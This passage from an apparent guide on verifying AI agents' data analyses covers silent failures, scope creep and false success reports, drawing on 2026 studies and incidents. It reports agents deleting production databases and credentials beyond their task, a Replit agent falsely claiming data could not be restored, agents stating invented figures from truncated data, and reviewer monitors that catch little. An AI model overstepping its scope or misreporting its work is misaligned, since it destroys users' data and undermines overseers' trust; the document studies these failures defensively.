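### Separate credentials for test and production

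Writing to a production database instead of a test copy can destroy data before anyone can inspect the change. In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the head of the company, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the incident was also scope creep.

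According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Giving an agent credentials that work only on the test system turns an attempt to change production into an announced error, but only if the agent can't find other credentials, so production tokens need to be stored where it can't read them.

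Agent software can also limit where an agent writes files. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code that makes its file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working directories. The setting would not have prevented the stale table, because scripts/results is inside the project. The changelog mentions only the editing tools, so a script the agent runs may still write elsewhere.

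Having a second model approve each action looks like a weaker barrier. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave an agent 45 ordinary computer tasks in settings altered to encourage a harmful shortcut, for example with extra files or decoy content. Without a reviewer, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best reviewing model, unsafe completions fell to 15 and safe completions stayed at 28. These figures also cover other kinds of harm, such as overly broad changes to permissions.

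Restricted access can protect a small analysis too. The analyst could have run the corrected script under an account that can read the trial data but write only to /home/ana/trial/results. The script would then have stopped with an exception when it tried to create scripts/results.

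## Silent non-execution: steps that never ran

Running a script under a restricted account exposes a misplaced table only if the exception stops the script. Many scripts catch exceptions and continue, so they end normally without saving anything, and the analyst opens the old results/table2.csv.

This is silent non-execution. It takes four forms, shown here for the exclusion of withdrawn patients. The counts assume the agent has already removed the eight duplicates.

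| Form | In the blood-pressure run | Patients left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never started | The agent writes a function for the exclusion and never calls it | 400 |
| Failed, and the code suppressed the failure | The function raises an exception, which the script catches and ignores | 400 |
| Ran on empty input | The function receives an empty list of withdrawn patients | 400 |
| Covered part of the data | The function receives only 10 of the 20 withdrawn patients | 390 |

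### Steps that never start

A model can answer without running the step. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 language models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. Some tasks needed a tool because the model couldn't guess the value the tool returned. Soni labels a missing call "Tool-Skip". Final accuracy can hide a skipped call, because a model that never calls the tool may score about the same as one that calls it and ignores the result.

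In a script, a cached result can keep a step from starting. Suppose the agent's first run saved each patient's change in changes.csv, and the script now begins like this:

```python
if Path("changes.csv").exists():
    changes = pd.read_csv("changes.csv")
else:
    changes = compute_changes(visits)
```

The data manager then corrects some readings in visits.csv, and the analyst asks for a new table. Because changes.csv already exists, the script skips the calculation and averages the old changes. The new table2.csv has today's date and the correct count of 380, but its means come from the uncorrected readings.

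### Defaults that hide a failure

The next script fails to exclude anyone, because the column is called `withdrawn` and the code looks for `withdrew`:

```python
patients = pd.read_csv("patients.csv").drop_duplicates("patient_id")  # 400

try:
    out = patients.loc[patients["withdrew"] == "Y", "patient_id"]
except KeyError:
    out = []    # default: nobody withdrew

included = patients[~patients["patient_id"].isin(out)]  # 400, not 380
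```

The misspelt name raises an exception. The `except` block catches it and supplies an empty list, so the last line, which removes everyone on that list, removes nobody.

Such a default can be reasonable in a script written for many trials, because a trial with no withdrawals may have no such column. But the code treats a missing column and a misspelt one the same way.

Coding models seem prone to writing code that hides failures. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that includes an instruction not to add broad try/catch blocks or "success-shaped fallbacks". OpenAI probably included that instruction because its models sometimes add them, though the guide doesn't give a rate.

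The software around an agent can also suppress errors. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's work on agents that learn from their own past runs. One model rejected a temperature setting (which controls randomness) of zero with an HTTP 400 error. The surrounding software caught and discarded the error, so every task failed while the log looked plausible. A count of successful model calls would have exposed this at once. In the same project, a hook that should have triggered a write never fired. These two faults and a dropped connection took up more calendar time than any of the research questions.

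### Results that cover part of the data

Many data services return long results in pages. One of the IBM agents had learned to keep requesting pages until one held fewer items than the page limit. It used 20 as the limit, but the default was five, so it stopped after the first page of five items and missed the rest. The rule had looked trustworthy because several earlier runs had produced it. Jayaram and colleagues replaced it with a rule to set the page size explicitly and continue until a page comes back empty.

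A service can also ignore the requested page size. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested 14 public research services by requesting more records than they allow per page, and six returned fewer than requested without an error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and reports on "the records" as if it had them all.

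Even if a tool returns a complete result, the model may receive only part of it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux system activity. The software between the tools and the model cut long results at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, about a third. Because the fields always came in the same order, the cuts kept removing the same ones. Among the shortened results, one field reached the model 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7%.

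The largest prompt used only 5.75% of the model's capacity, so the missing text would easily have fit. In a controlled test where the agent had other ways to find the faulty process, it succeeded in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them, but it made 28% more tool calls with the cuts. On a recording from a real deployment where the fault was harder to spot, it succeeded in none of five runs with the cuts and three of six without them. The samples are small, but the results suggest that missing data does most harm when the answer appears in only one place.

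Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how agents respond to partial data. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a revenue table, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. To isolate the effect of the missing rows, they made a tool fail at the same point in each task and changed only what it returned. They used 27 tasks and four models, with three runs of each combination.

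| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported a failure or gave no result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Every task offered another way to get the data, so an agent that noticed the problem could still succeed. When agents received an explicit denial instead of partial data, wrong answers fell from 25% to zero with DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% with Llama-3.1-8B.

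Comparing an agent's answer with its tool outputs does little to catch these errors. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that looked for the answer's figures in those outputs and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. In their main experiment, the monitor reduced the rate of wrong answers after truncated results only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 is the correct total of the rows the agent received, so recalculating it from those rows gives the same figure. An instruction never to invent values didn't help, because the agent hadn't detected that anything was missing. Catching the error requires a figure from outside the run, such as the number of rows in the original table.

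Agents also leave files unread when every tool works. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five tasks that involved reviewing a collection of files, all small enough to fit in the models' context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had read all the lines needed to spot them, and 1.8% when they had not. The researchers designed the collections to demand thorough reading, and simpler ones did not reliably produce unread files. An agent is therefore much less likely to skip one of two CSV files.

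Their coverage measure would also work for an ordinary analysis. They listed the lines that occur in only one file, then searched for them in the tool outputs in the trace. If none of a file's unique lines appears there, the agent never saw the file's contents. When a script processes the files, the trace should include row counts instead, because a program can process a file without displaying any of it.

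### Wu's study of a production system

Experiments like these end after one task, so they can't show how long a missing step goes unnoticed in daily use. Wu followed a personal-assistant agent that had been running continuously since early March 2026. It had about 40 scheduled jobs, used eight model providers and sent its owner replies and summaries through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked healthy. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

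| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | macOS lacked a command that the code relied on, so a wrapper reported every tool as unavailable |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | 67 checks ran no code and passed |
| Fabrication from contaminated input | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
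| Omitted operation or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Nobody added a new job to the schedule |

Not all of the 22 incidents were silent non-execution. One, for example, was a case of wrong output, in which a model sometimes left out a line and a program that read the lines by position put the wrong text in the title.

The 13-hour silence began when the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The system reserved that name for the model's instructions to reply with a fixed code when nothing needs attention. Another component removes the code before sending the message, so every reply reached the owner empty.

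The 67 checks belonged to the system's own daily audit. The audit program looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but these checks stored it in a field with a different name. The program ran an empty string 67 times, which raises no error, and counted 67 passes. This went on for "months", which can't mean more than about three because the system was new. Wu found the problem after deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass.

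In another incident, a new daily analysis job never ran. The programmers had written, tested, registered and deployed it, but nobody had manually added it to the computer's schedule. One checking program searched for only one of two possible warnings. Another didn't check whether its update to the schedule had succeeded, and reported success when the computer had rejected the update. The job left no log because it had never started. Wu's remedy was a program that compares the list of registered jobs with the actual schedule.

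The false industry analysis came from a nightly job that looked for common themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character cut off a request to a language model, and the model service returned an error. The script printed the error message to standard output, the channel meant for results, instead of standard error, the channel for diagnostics. The next step treated that output as a summary of the notes. Another model call then received text such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the owner. This counts as silent non-execution because the model never produced the summary. Redirecting the error messages to standard error kept them out of the next step's input.

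A person reading the system's output found roughly 70% of the silent failures, although 4,286 unit tests and 827 audit checks were running. Wu made it a routine to spend half an hour a week reading the messages as a user would, with no coding. The owner could notice that a daily summary hadn't arrived or looked shallow. An error in a table of means is much less obvious, so reading the output would probably catch a smaller share of errors in a data analysis.

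Wu also found that the audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could not have prevented any of them, though it would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would fully or partly protect against 13 of the 15 happening again.

Two days after someone fixed a script that lacked an import statement, an automated tool left the same statement out of eight others. The missing import raised an exception in each script, but a handler caught it and let the job continue, so all eight skipped a new validation step while their tests passed. After finding one silent error, it's therefore worth adding a check for it to every script where it could occur.

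These figures describe one system with one owner, who may have been unusually attentive. The system's operators, Wu and Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents, and nobody repeated the work independently. Claude also helped build the system and write the incident reports, and it drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision, so a misreading at one stage could carry over to the others. Wu has published the reports, so others can check them.

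The sample leaves out anything the tests caught in time, so it can't show how well tests work in general. It also leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the end, which may include the longest ones.

### Exit codes and step records

An exit code is a useful first check for uncaught exceptions, but the script with the misspelt column still returns zero. A pipe can also mask a failure code. If the analyst runs `python table2.py | tee log.txt` to save a copy of the output, the shell normally returns the exit code of `tee`, which can succeed even when the script fails. In Bash, `set -o pipefail` makes the combined command fail if either program does.

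A step record is more informative. Each step writes down how many rows it received and how many it passed on:

```
step                 rows in   rows out
read patients.csv          -        408
remove duplicates        408        400
exclude withdrawn        400        400
average by arm           400          2
```

The third line shows an exclusion that excluded nobody. If the agent never called the function, that line would be missing, so the analyst needs to compare the record with the list of requested steps. The enrolment log supplies the expected number of withdrawals, and a line of code can stop the script if the exclusion removes any other number:

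```python
removed = len(patients) - len(included)
if removed != 20:
    raise ValueError(f"expected to exclude 20 patients, excluded {removed}")
```

This line must come after the `try` block, because a broad `except` could catch the new exception as well.

The script has to calculate these numbers from the data. One of Wu's weekly jobs always wrote in its status file that a language model had produced the review, even when the call had failed and the job had substituted leftover headings.

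The record also needs to include the size of every tool result before truncation. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested the effect of limiting a coding agent's tool results to 30,000 bytes. The logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the limit had ever truncated a result.

Without an enrolment log, the analyst can still test whether a filter has any effect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes a value-swap check, in which the analyst changes the filter's value and looks for a change in the count. In tests on public research services, the check caught 26 of 28 filters that a service had ignored because the filter's name was wrong. In the blood-pressure data, excluding patients marked "yes" leaves 400, and so does excluding those marked "no", because the column contains only "Y" and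 "N". With the right codes, the two counts are 380 and 20. The check can raise a false alarm when two groups are the same size, as they would be if each treatment arm had 190 patients.

Another check in that study uses the fact that a filter and its opposite should divide the records between them:

N(withdrawn) + N(not withdrawn) = N(all)

If a service ignores the filter, the counts of patients who match it and patients who don't both come back as 400, and their sum of 800 shows the error. This check wouldn't catch the problem with the filter for "yes", because the counts are 0 and 400, which add up to the correct total.

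### Timestamps, marker records and clean reruns

If changes.csv is older than the corrected visits.csv, the cached changes are out of date. The date on table2.csv doesn't show this, because the script did write a new table. Comparing dates can also fail, because copying a file can preserve its old date and make the newer readings look older. A safer method is to store hashes of visits.csv and the script alongside the cached changes and recalculate them whenever either hash differs, since a change in the code also makes the cache out of date.

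A marker record is an invented record with a known outcome. The analyst adds two patients to the end of both files, in a copy of the data:

| Patient | Arm | Withdrawn | Visit 1 | Visit 3 | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | MARKER-IN | N | 150 | 100 | A row with a mean change of −50 |
| M2 | MARKER-OUT | Y | 150 | 100 | No row |

If MARKER-IN is missing, the script may have read only part of a file or used cached changes. If MARKER-OUT appears, the exclusion didn't work. Both the misspelt column and the filter for "yes" would fail this test.

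Markers at the end of a file don't show that everything in the middle arrived. Sehgal and colleagues found that smolagents, a framework for building agents, removes the middle of any tool result longer than 20,000 characters. Markers can also mislead if the script averages only the two arms it knows about, because both markers will disappear. The missing MARKER-IN is then a false alarm, and the missing MARKER-OUT doesn't show whether the exclusion ran.

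For a clean rerun, the analyst copies the script and the two original data files into an empty folder, runs the whole script and compares the new table with the one the agent delivered. The folder has no changes.csv, so the script has to recalculate the changes. The comparison also exposes a step that the agent ran by hand and never put in the script, such as removing the duplicates. Any absolute paths need to point to the new folder, because otherwise the script will read the old files.

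A clean rerun won't expose the misspelt column, because the script includes 400 patients both times. It also wouldn't have exposed Wu's unscheduled job, which would have worked if someone had started it by hand.

### "Nothing found" and "could not look"

Wu's 60-day silent failure was in a backup to an external drive. The operators tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks before they found in the operating system's log that macOS was denying scheduled jobs access to the drive. macOS had also been denying access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu then changed the tools to store their error messages separately and label access denials explicitly.

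An empty result needs a statement of what the program examined. For the exclusion, the script could print one of these messages:

```
found 20 withdrawn patients in 400 records
found 0 withdrawn patients in 400 records
could not look for withdrawn patients: no column "withdrew"
```

Without the second and third messages, the next step would receive an empty list in both cases. The second can be correct in a trial where no one dropped out, but the third should always stop the run.

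The same rule applies when several agents share the work. In a separate set of runs, Sehgal and colleagues found that 98 of 554 worker agents passed nothing to the agent writing the final answer. That agent could not tell whether a worker had searched and found nothing or had run out of steps. Each worker should therefore have to report what it searched, even if it found nothing.

Partial results need a label too, ideally with advice on how to get the rest. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 518 cases in which software shortened a coding agent's tool output and marked the cut. The agent's next action narrowed the request in 76.9% of cases when the notice suggested a way to recover, such as a narrower search, and in 44.0% when it didn't. Only 50 notices lacked a suggestion, and the study did not assign the two kinds at random, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

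A program that summarises checks should also list crashed checks separately from passes and failures, because a check that crashes has not examined anything. Wu's audit once counted only the failed checks, not the crashed ones, and reported that every rule held.

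## Scope creep: changes nobody asked for

Counting patients at each step exposes exclusions that never ran, as well as ones nobody requested. In one of the earlier runs, an unrequested removal of 12 outliers left 368 patients instead of 380.

Scope creep takes three forms:

| Form | In the blood-pressure run | Where it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra edits to files or code | The agent also rewrites the script for table 1 | A comparison of the files before and after |
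| Changes to the data | It drops outliers, fills in missing readings or overwrites patients.csv | Patient counts, counts of readings, file hashes |
| Changes to the method | It adjusts the means for age, or reports a percentage change | The code, and the closing report if the agent mentions it |

Unrequested code edits are often only a nuisance, because a reviewer can find and undo them. Unrequested changes to the data or method matter more in an analysis, because they can alter the result without being visible in it. Someone reading a table of means can't tell whether the agent removed outliers or adjusted for age. Some of these changes are statistically sound, but if the agent doesn't report them, the analyst will describe the numbers wrongly.

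### The 12 missing patients

Suppose the trial has two arms of equal size, and the agent removed every patient whose blood pressure fell by 35 mmHg or more. Two of those patients were in arm A and ten in arm B, and in both arms their average fall was 40 mmHg.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolled | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Withdrew | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Should be in the analysis | 190 | 190 | 380 |
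| Are in the analysis | 188 | 180 | 368 |
| Mean change with all eligible patients | −10.0 | −8.0 | |
| Mean change without the outliers | −9.7 | −6.2 | |

Arm A's advantage grows from 2.0 to 3.5 mmHg. Removing the patients might be right if someone mistyped their readings, but not if the treatment worked unusually well for them. The readings alone may not show which happened.

The first four rows are a patient-flow count, which accounts for every patient between enrolment and analysis. It shows that 12 patients are missing, most of them from one arm. The written plan lists withdrawal as the only reason to leave anyone out, so these patients shouldn't be missing.

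Comparing patient numbers instead of totals shows who is missing:

```python
expected = set(patients.loc[patients["withdrawn"] == "N", "patient_id"])
used = set(analysed["patient_id"])
print(sorted(expected - used))   # the 12 patients
print(sorted(used - expected))   # should be empty
```

This works even when errors cancel in the total, as when an agent keeps eight duplicates and drops eight outliers.

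Neither check reveals missing readings that the agent has filled in. Suppose 15 patients have no reading at visit 3, and the agent uses their visit 1 readings instead. The analysis then includes all 380 patients, but 15 have a change of exactly zero. If the other 365 have a mean change of −10.0, the overall mean becomes −9.6. To detect this, the analyst would have to compare the number of readings in visits.csv with the number the script used.

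### Undisclosed choices

Every optional step in an analysis adds another way to reach a result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes p-hacking as trying one reasonable choice after another until a result is statistically significant, then reporting only that result. The examples in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) include removing outliers, choosing variables and analysing subgroups.

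A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If two treatments work equally well and an agent tries k independent analyses, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is about 40% for ten analyses. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but a reader who sees one analysis has no way to correct for the other nine. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. As *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out, a large set of defensible choices creates the problem even when researchers aren't consciously fishing for a result.

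Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how far such choices can move an agent's conclusions. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, real data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Each agent's prompt included a short paragraph giving it a belief on one side of the dispute. The prompt told it to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents per belief produced 160 reports in all.

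Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results from the same data. On immigration, the average gap between the two sides was 0.020, about 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views in an earlier study of the same data. A gap of 0.008 remained after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes.

The anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents began with nearly identical estimates, which diverged as the agents decided what to try next. An anti-immigration agent took a negative estimate as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent with a similar estimate attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. The agents' choice of which model to report widened the gap further.

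Little of this was visible in the finished analyses. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86%). Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority found no major error in 31 of them (78%), though the experts often disagreed with one another, so this second figure is rough. The AI and the experts both saw a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as in a published paper, which left out the 99 models the agent didn't choose.

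These agents were allowed to choose their methods, so their choices weren't scope creep, but the reader is in the same position as if they were. A request such as "show that the new drug works better" may influence an agent much as the stated beliefs did.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* gave agents a more direct instruction, to pick whichever defensible approach came closest to supporting a hypothesis, and found a smaller effect. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% with one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% with another, with overlapping confidence intervals for both. The instruction affected one agent's written verdict more than its estimates, so it is worth comparing an agent's conclusion with its numbers as well as with the plan.

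Miao and colleagues also propose a way to detect a lucky or convenient choice of analysis. Their m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis would lead to a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. One agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so an analyst could afford a few dozen runs for an important result.

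### Extra edits by coding agents

The largest counts of unrequested edits come from software. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful code changes that 18 models made through GitHub's Copilot CLI. They undid each block of changed lines on its own and reran the tests for the task. If a test then failed, the block was needed:

necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

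On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, the tests showed that an average of 11.3% of the code blocks in the agents' changes were unneeded, compared with 13.6% for human developers. But the tests miss some needed behaviour, and when the program's behaviour was also checked, the agents did worse than the developers. The agents typically changed more than twice as many lines as the developers, but most of their extra edits were tests and documentation.

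Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed changed how the program behaved. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while making the fix and hardly any while debugging, so reviewers can't find them just by looking for leftover test prints.

Asking a question can also prompt extra edits. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewer and a critic challenge a coding agent's work. In one task, the agent had to add an option to a function that writes tables. It solved the task in 24 lines without the reviewer. When the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, the agent added that function and removed an existing setting, and the new 32-line version failed the hidden tests. Similarly, an analyst who asks "Are there any outliers?" may get back a table with the outliers removed.

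Agents also act outside the code they are editing. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran agents on 500 harmless tasks, each with a chance to overstep. One was a casual request to clean up a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old backup of login credentials. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files, including the only copy of the credentials. The next table covers the same three models in each agent's software.

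| Agent software | Runs with an out-of-scope action, by model | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 11.8% to 27.7% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% to 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0% to 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 0.2% to 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks the user before it continues, while the other three ran with permissive settings. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, so the software made more difference than the choice of model. The rates are probably a little high, because when a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of the violations flagged by the automatic judge weren't violations. The tasks also included deliberate traps, which an ordinary folder of trial data may not contain.

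### Documents that change during editing

An agent can damage data by accident. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation, from 52 fields. Every editing task is paired with one that undoes it. In one pair, the model splits a ledger into a file for each expense category, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so the original serves as the reference answer.

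A separate program for each field compared the restored document with the original. It ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg instead of 200 g. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, which makes 20 interactions, with 19 models. The three best scored as follows, out of 100:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
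| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These three models lost an average of 25%, compared with about half across all 19. Most of the loss came in large drops rather than gradually, with about 80% from round trips that lost at least ten points each. Many other round trips were nearly perfect, so checking only one or two edits could be falsely reassuring.

The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. An analyst who relies on counting rows can miss these alterations, because a file can keep all 1,200 visits even when some of the readings have changed.

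Scores were lower for longer documents. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 interactions on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Giving it basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered its score slightly, from 71.5 to 68.3.

A low score can reflect an unrequested change or a requested edit done badly, and the study doesn't separate the two. Nobody corrected the models between steps, and newer models have since replaced them. The tasks also excluded anything a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. For the blood-pressure data, having the agent write a script is probably safer than letting it retype the file, because a script changes only the cells it addresses and the analyst can read it.

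### The Replit deletion

In the best-known case of scope creep, an AI agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using the agent, made by the online programming platform Replit, to build an app. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the project was at the time under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system, and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

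The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database. That was false, and he recovered the data himself. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr accused the agent of trying to conceal the deletion.

Most of the evidence comes from one angry customer, Lemkin. The Stack notes that he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" may overstate the status of a quickly built test project. But Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable.

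The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still make the changes it prohibited. Replit's response included automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback and working on a planning-only mode for the agent.

### Writing the plan first

The first check on scope creep is an analysis plan that the analyst writes before the agent sees the data. For the blood-pressure table, it could be this short:

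```
population:  all enrolled patients except those who withdrew
duplicates:  count each patient once
outcome:     visit 3 minus visit 1, in mmHg
missing:     leave out patients without both readings; report how many
outliers:    keep all; list any change of 35 mmHg or more
method:      mean per arm, no control variables
may change:  scripts/table2.py, results/table2.csv
```

This resembles the execution contract that Dutta and Moharir have an agent write, but here the analyst makes the choices. The lines about outliers and control variables rule out things the agent might otherwise add.

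A plan needs to fix more than the outcome. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between opposing agents even after specifying in advance which quantity to estimate, because the agents could still vary the rest of the analysis.

An agent can produce a result within minutes, so an analyst could run the analysis, look at the answer and then write a "plan" that fits it. To guard against this, the analyst can save the plan somewhere that records the date, before anyone compares the arms. In a trial, the analyst can do this before the data manager releases the treatment assignments.

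### Permissions and diffs

Written limits help, but it's unclear how much. Qu and colleagues removed from 76 tasks the paragraph stating what the agent could touch, and the share of Claude Code runs that went out of scope rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When they also varied other features of the tasks, the effect shrank to 2.6 points for the one model they tested this way.

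The analyst should therefore make the original data read-only. Removing write permission from patients.csv is weak protection if the agent runs under the analyst's own account, because the agent can restore the permission or replace the file. Running the agent under a separate restricted account, as suggested for the misplaced table, or in a container that mounts the data folder read-only is stronger. The agent then has to save any cleaned data under a new name. Protecting the original files also keeps a clean rerun meaningful, because rerunning a script on files the agent has altered will reproduce the altered result.

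The plan's list of files that may change covers everything else. Comparing hashes before and after the run, as for a misplaced table, shows whether any other file changed. It doesn't show what changed inside a permitted file, which takes a line-by-line diff. Suppose the analyst asks only for means rounded to one decimal place, and the diff of the script looks like this:

```diff
  df = df[df["withdrawn"] == "N"]
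+ df = df[df["change"] > -35]
- table = df.groupby("arm")["change"].mean()
+ table = df.groupby("arm")["change"].mean().round(1)
```

A minus sign marks a deleted line, and a plus sign marks a new one. The change to the last line is the rounding. The new second line removes the outliers, which was not part of the request.

A diff needs an earlier version, so it can't help with the first draft of a script. The analyst has to compare that draft with the plan, looking for any line that filters, fills in or adjusts data. Later edits are easier to review if the analyst requests one change at a time, because any other altered line stands out.

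Diffs of data files can be cluttered with formatting changes. If the agent opens visits.csv and saves it again, the software may write 142 as 142.0 in every row, which makes it hard to find the one reading whose value changed. With both versions loaded in pandas, `before.compare(after)` lists only the cells with different values, provided both tables have the same rows and columns.

### A required list of deviations

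The analyst should also require the agent to list every departure from the plan, with its reason and its effect on the result, or to write "none". An entry for the outliers would look like this:

```
plan:    keep all outliers
done:    removed 12 patients with falls of 35 mmHg or more
reason:  suspected measurement errors
effect:  arm A -10.0 to -9.7; arm B -8.0 to -6.2
```

Such a list turns scope creep into an announced error, but it is likely to be incomplete. In the closest test, Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of their own code changes and drop whatever they couldn't justify. About two thirds of the dropped blocks (65.7%) were unneeded, but the models found only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks. Listed changes are therefore worth checking, but a reply of "none" is weak evidence that the model made no extra changes, so the analyst still has to count the patients.

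Automatic removal caught more unneeded code but also broke more changes. The researchers removed every block that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests could pass without. This caught 67.3% of the unneeded code, but about 11% of the changes then no longer solved the task. An analyst can still use the same method by hand, by removing one suspicious line from the script and rerunning it to see whether the table changes. Removing the outlier filter, for example, returns the count to 380 and arm B's mean to −8.0.

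### When the plan is wrong

Strict limits can prevent an agent from fixing real problems. If someone typed a reading of 142 as 1420, an agent that strictly follows a plan to keep all outliers will include an impossible number in the mean and do worse than one that uses some judgement. Developers face the same trade-off. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to keep an agent in scope while still letting it persist through obstacles.

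But an agent can propose a correction without making it. It can produce the table as planned, point out the reading of 1420 and ask whether to correct it. The analyst can then look up the original record, which the agent probably can't do.

Asking first doesn't seem to reduce the number of completed tasks by much. In the comparison by Qu and colleagues, OpenHands overstepped least and also completed the largest share of tasks. The out-of-scope rates exclude runs that timed out, and the four products differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that asking has no effect on completion. Asking also takes up the analyst's time, and someone asked about every small step may start approving them all without reading.

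A proposal can also make p-hacking easier if it shows how the change would affect the result. An analyst who learns that removing 12 patients raises arm A's advantage from 2.0 to 3.5 mmHg may find the case for removing them more convincing than it is. The agent should therefore first describe the problem with the readings, without showing which arm the patients were in or how removing them would change the means. Once the analyst has decided, the agent can calculate the effect for the list of deviations. An analyst who has already seen the results with and without those patients should report both.

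## False success reports

The list of deviations is one part of the agent's closing report, and the rest can be wrong too. Suppose the agent finishes the blood-pressure table and writes:

> I removed the eight duplicate rows, which left 392 patients, and excluded the 20 who withdrew. I confirmed the means with a second calculation, so Table 2 is correct.

The analyst can compare each claim with the trace:

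| Claim | What the trace shows | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed eight duplicate rows | The row count falls from 408 to 400 | Supported |
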